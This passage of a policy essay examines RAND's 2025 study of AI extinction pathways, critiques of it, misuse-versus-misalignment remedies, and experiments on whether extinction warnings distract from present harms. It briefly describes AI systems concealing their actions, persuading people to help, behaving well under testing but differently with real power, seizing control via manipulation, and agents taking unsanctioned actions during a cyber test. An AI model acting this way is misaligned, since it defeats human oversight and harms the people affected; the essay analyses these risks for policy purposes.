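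### RAND's test of three ways to kill everyone

The example assumed that the pandemic could not end humanity. How far is an event that kills millions from one that kills everyone? Three RAND researchers examined this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

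The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction. They considered nuclear war, engineered germs and deliberate heating of the planet.

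They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if a system fired all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

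Germs were harder to dismiss. Vermeer writes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and it would have to kill 99.9999% to leave 8,000. The team thought a combination of germs could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to find and kill them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as concluding that the researchers could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

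Heating the planet came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat but found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it.

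According to the study, an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

On these findings, an ordinary mass-casualty attack would fall far short of extinction. The hypothetical pandemic leaves more than 99% of people alive. The researchers also concluded that extinction by any of the three methods was implausible unless someone or something deliberately sought it. Most terrorists want their own side to survive, so a politician who calls every AI-assisted bioweapon an existential risk is assuming either a much rarer kind of attacker or a disease that spreads out of control.

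The gap is narrower if disasters combine. The report notes that a germ wouldn't need to be as lethal if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. A collapsed society would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The report gives no probability for either case, so it doesn't show whether one pandemic in 200 is a reasonable guess.

### What the three scenarios leave out

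*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors seldom kill everybody. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI system that took power in a similar way could then cause human extinction by any method, over any length of time. If so, the difficulty of killing 8 billion people in one campaign matters little.

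A commenter under the post replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that a rogue system would still have a limited set of tools. The commenter also wanted a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The post suggests that an AI system might manipulate the media or hire people with stolen money, but describes all of this as speculative. It identifies a gap in the study but does not show how likely a takeover is.

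The scenarios also leave out the indifferent machine that Altman described in 2015. It would not aim to make people extinct, so it would not meet RAND's first requirement.

The scenarios also leave out futures in which people survive but stop making the important decisions. Alvin Moon, a mathematician who worked on the extinction study, later addressed that subject with Boudreaux in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, and keep the expertise and institutional knowledge they would need. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency. A permanent loss of this kind might be existential by Ord's definition, but the 2025 study would not have counted it.

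Even studies of mass killing use different thresholds. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes events that kill "all or almost all humans". A plague with 800,000 survivors would presumably qualify, though RAND would not call it extinction.

The RAND study is therefore much more informative about misuse than about misalignment. It gives good reasons to keep most weapons attacks out of the extinction row, but it didn't examine the routes to extinction that people fear most from machines with the wrong aims.

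### Allies, tests and institutions

The best argument for the wider meaning is political. Few legislators take superintelligence seriously, but officials in defence ministries and health departments already worry about biological weapons. If "existential risk" covers both, people who care about either have a reason to support the same agency.

Broad coalitions did form, but often without the word "existential". *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in Science by Yoshua Bengio and others, groups large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control as "extreme" risks. The governments at Bletchley Park agreed on the word "catastrophic". With these terms, both groups could include survivable disasters without calling them existential.

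Research on campaign messages gives a reason to talk about nearer harms, but not to call them existential risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. The researchers argue that warnings of extinction fail to hold the public's attention because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives.

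A coalition can also change its founders' priorities. Allies who joined because of bioweapons will want money for biodefense, and may lose interest once they get it.

A second argument, which Amodei made to the Senate in 2023, is that misuse gives governments something to practise on. Tests of biological misuse can use a comparison group. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes two early studies in which some people planned a biological attack with only the internet, while others also had a language model. Neither study found a significant difference in how workable the plans were. Later tests by Anthropic and OpenAI gave more evidence that models could help. Officials who followed this work could learn how to design a test and when to change their minds.

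Some of that experience carries over to misalignment. But a test with volunteers measures what people can do with a model that cooperates. A misaligned model might behave well during the test and differently once it had real power. An agency that practises only on misuse could become very good at handling it and still be unprepared for misalignment, which is the harder problem.

Institutions may be the most durable benefit of the wider meaning. For example, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people during the British institute's routine cyber test, so a test of hacking skill produced evidence about control. Emergency services could also be useful. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) proposes response plans for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, and a team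 that already responds to cyberattacks would have a head start.

An institution can help address loss of control only if somebody asks it to work on the problem. Britain asked its institution to do so, but the American centre's 2025 instructions included only examples from security.

### Remedies that do not transfer

The main argument that the wider meaning distorted the division is that the two dangers need different remedies. A company can limit who uses a powerful model, check customers' identities and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. These measures are meant to stop dangerous users. But if the model itself has the wrong aims, an honest scientist who has passed every check, or the company's own staff, could set off the disaster.

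Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the conflict may be more fundamental, at least for artificial general intelligence. A misaligned system might disempower humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. A perfectly obedient one would give whoever controlled it the means to do the same. Alignment could therefore reduce the risk of the first catastrophe while making the second easier to cause.

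They reason that nobody can carry out a deliberate plan with a machine that doesn't follow instructions. Alignment techniques make a system predictable and helpful, which is what a criminal or a dictator would need from it. Researchers also want systems to be "corrigible", meaning that people can change a system's goals after building it, but someone who steals such a system could change its goals too. Similarly, releasing a model's weights to the public helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few companies to monopolise the technology, but it also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it.

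A government that calls both dangers "existential risk" could easily miss this. Its officials might fund alignment research to reduce the total risk without asking who would control the aligned system.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list several measures that should reduce one risk without increasing the other, such as slowing a race between companies, requiring outside assessments before release and making developers liable for harm. They emphasize measures like these more than narrow technical fixes. They call their conclusions about alignment techniques speculative because nobody has built the systems in question. Many of the measures would help with both dangers, so a government that confused the two might still choose reasonable policies.

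Officials could also mistake success on one problem for success on both. Suppose the government in the invented example halves the chance of the pandemic, from 10% to 5%. If the two disasters never happen together, the chance that either occurs falls from 10.05% to 5.05%, and expected deaths fall from 9 million to 6.5 million. The chance of extinction stays at 0.05%. A minister who called both disasters existential risks could truthfully announce that existential risk had nearly halved, and listeners would think humanity was much less likely to die out.

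The speeches and reports described earlier contain no documented case of a government making exactly this mistake. The usual safeguard is to report the dangers separately, as the Bletchley organisers and most company frameworks did. That works even when politicians speak loosely, as long as the people who set the budgets read more than the summary.

The last criticism is that using extreme language for ordinary disasters wastes credibility. If leaders call a cyberattack existential and everyone survives it, the public may conclude that existential risks are survivable. People would then take a later warning about actual extinction less seriously.

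This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In 2024 the Lords committee complained of "apocalyptic concerns" about AI. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports that the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, worried about missing out on AI's benefits because of "far-off and improbable risks". She also feared that predictions of an apocalypse, some of them from technology companies, would lead to rules that shut out smaller competitors. Two think-tank researchers quoted in the same article called the Bletchley summit's emphasis on existential risk misguided. All of them objected to the focus on human extinction, so a speaker who used the phrase strictly would have faced the same complaint.

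Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to safety but may backfire because the issue is so emotive. No study seems to have tested whether calling a survivable disaster "existential" rather than "catastrophic" changes how much people trust the speaker, though such an experiment would be easy to run.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

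A different complaint is that talk of existential risk takes attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. An essay in Undark argues that people can address both in theory, but that money and attention are finite in practice. This complaint concerns the phrase in its narrow sense. The wider meaning might even reduce the problem, since Harris used it to bring present harms back into the discussion.

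Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It is supposed to do this by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate the policy debate, helping companies direct discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for problems that do not exist yet. Each effect needs evidence that it exists, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it leaves less attention or money for present harms. On investment, they accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the rise or that the rise left less for present harms. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

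Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the argument in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 Americans; the second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. In the first and third experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and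 how much it would matter.

The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. "Clear" marks the effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for this.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
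|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (clear) | Not asked | +0.25 (clear) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (clear) | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, the other three rows should show falls, but only one figure does. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more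 capable of doing so.

In an announcement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, overstates the findings when it takes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The experiments measured what members of the public thought after reading a few headlines. They did not test whether months of coverage would have a different effect, and they can't show how a minister divides a budget or which witnesses a committee invites. A person can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a government can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas,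 funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

There is some indirect evidence about legislators. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, including those with Altman and Amodei. Leach agrees with the critics that the hearings neglected present harms, but attributes this to three beliefs, none of them a fear of extinction, that company witnesses promoted and senators adopted: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to lead.

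One example of the promise of AI is Stuart Russell's estimate that general AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Another is Blumenthal's reply to people who wanted a pause, in which he compared AI to a gold rush and did not think a pause would happen. On Leach's account, the promise of AI did more than the fear of it to crowd out discussion of discrimination and surveillance. But Leach set out to find widely shared beliefs about technology and did not measure how much time warnings of disaster took up.

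Press coverage also gives little support to the charge that talk of existential risk distracted from present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared outlets in six countries and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category. Official policy was more mixed. Biden's 2023 order covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as weapons and loss of control, while the Bletchley organisers left most present harms to other meetings.

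### The word or the evidence?

Judging whether the wider meaning changed anything requires knowing what governments would have done without it. Much of the work on misuse was already under way when the loosest uses appeared. The State Department's weapons bureau asked for a study of AI in October 2022. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for dangerous information about weapons before releasing it in March 2023, and the British taskforce began that April. Harris first called cyberattacks and bioweapons existential in November 2023.

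The people who argued for testing models for biological misuse mostly used terms other than "existential risk". Amodei told senators that biological attacks threatened national security, and used "existential risk" for something else. If every politician had used the terms as he did, defence and health officials would still have had good reason to run these tests, because an attack that kills 50,000 people is worth preventing even if it could not kill everyone.

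The later decisions also fit changes in the evidence fairly well, and neither came just after a politician had redefined a word. Companies added safeguards in 2025, when their tests could no longer rule out that models would help novices make weapons. Most of the British institute's posts on cyber abilities came in 2026, after models had become much better at hacking.

Vocabulary most plausibly influenced the Commons committee, because it still wanted the security services to take the lead after it had dropped most of its material on weapons. The earlier mixture of meanings may have led the committee to choose them, or the MPs may have thought any grave danger belonged with the security services. In either case, this was only a recommendation, and the British institute went on studying loss of control.

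If "existential risk" had meant only rogue superintelligence, officials could have seen more clearly that work on bioweapons did almost nothing to reduce that danger. But they might also have found it easier to cut a small programme whose subject many of their colleagues considered science fiction. Nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

Britain and the United States offer a rough comparison. Their institutes had similar evidence and similar official language, but the British one kept working on loss of control while the American one concentrated on security. The two governments also had different politics and gave their institutes very different budgets, and either could explain the divergence better than the meaning of "existential" does.
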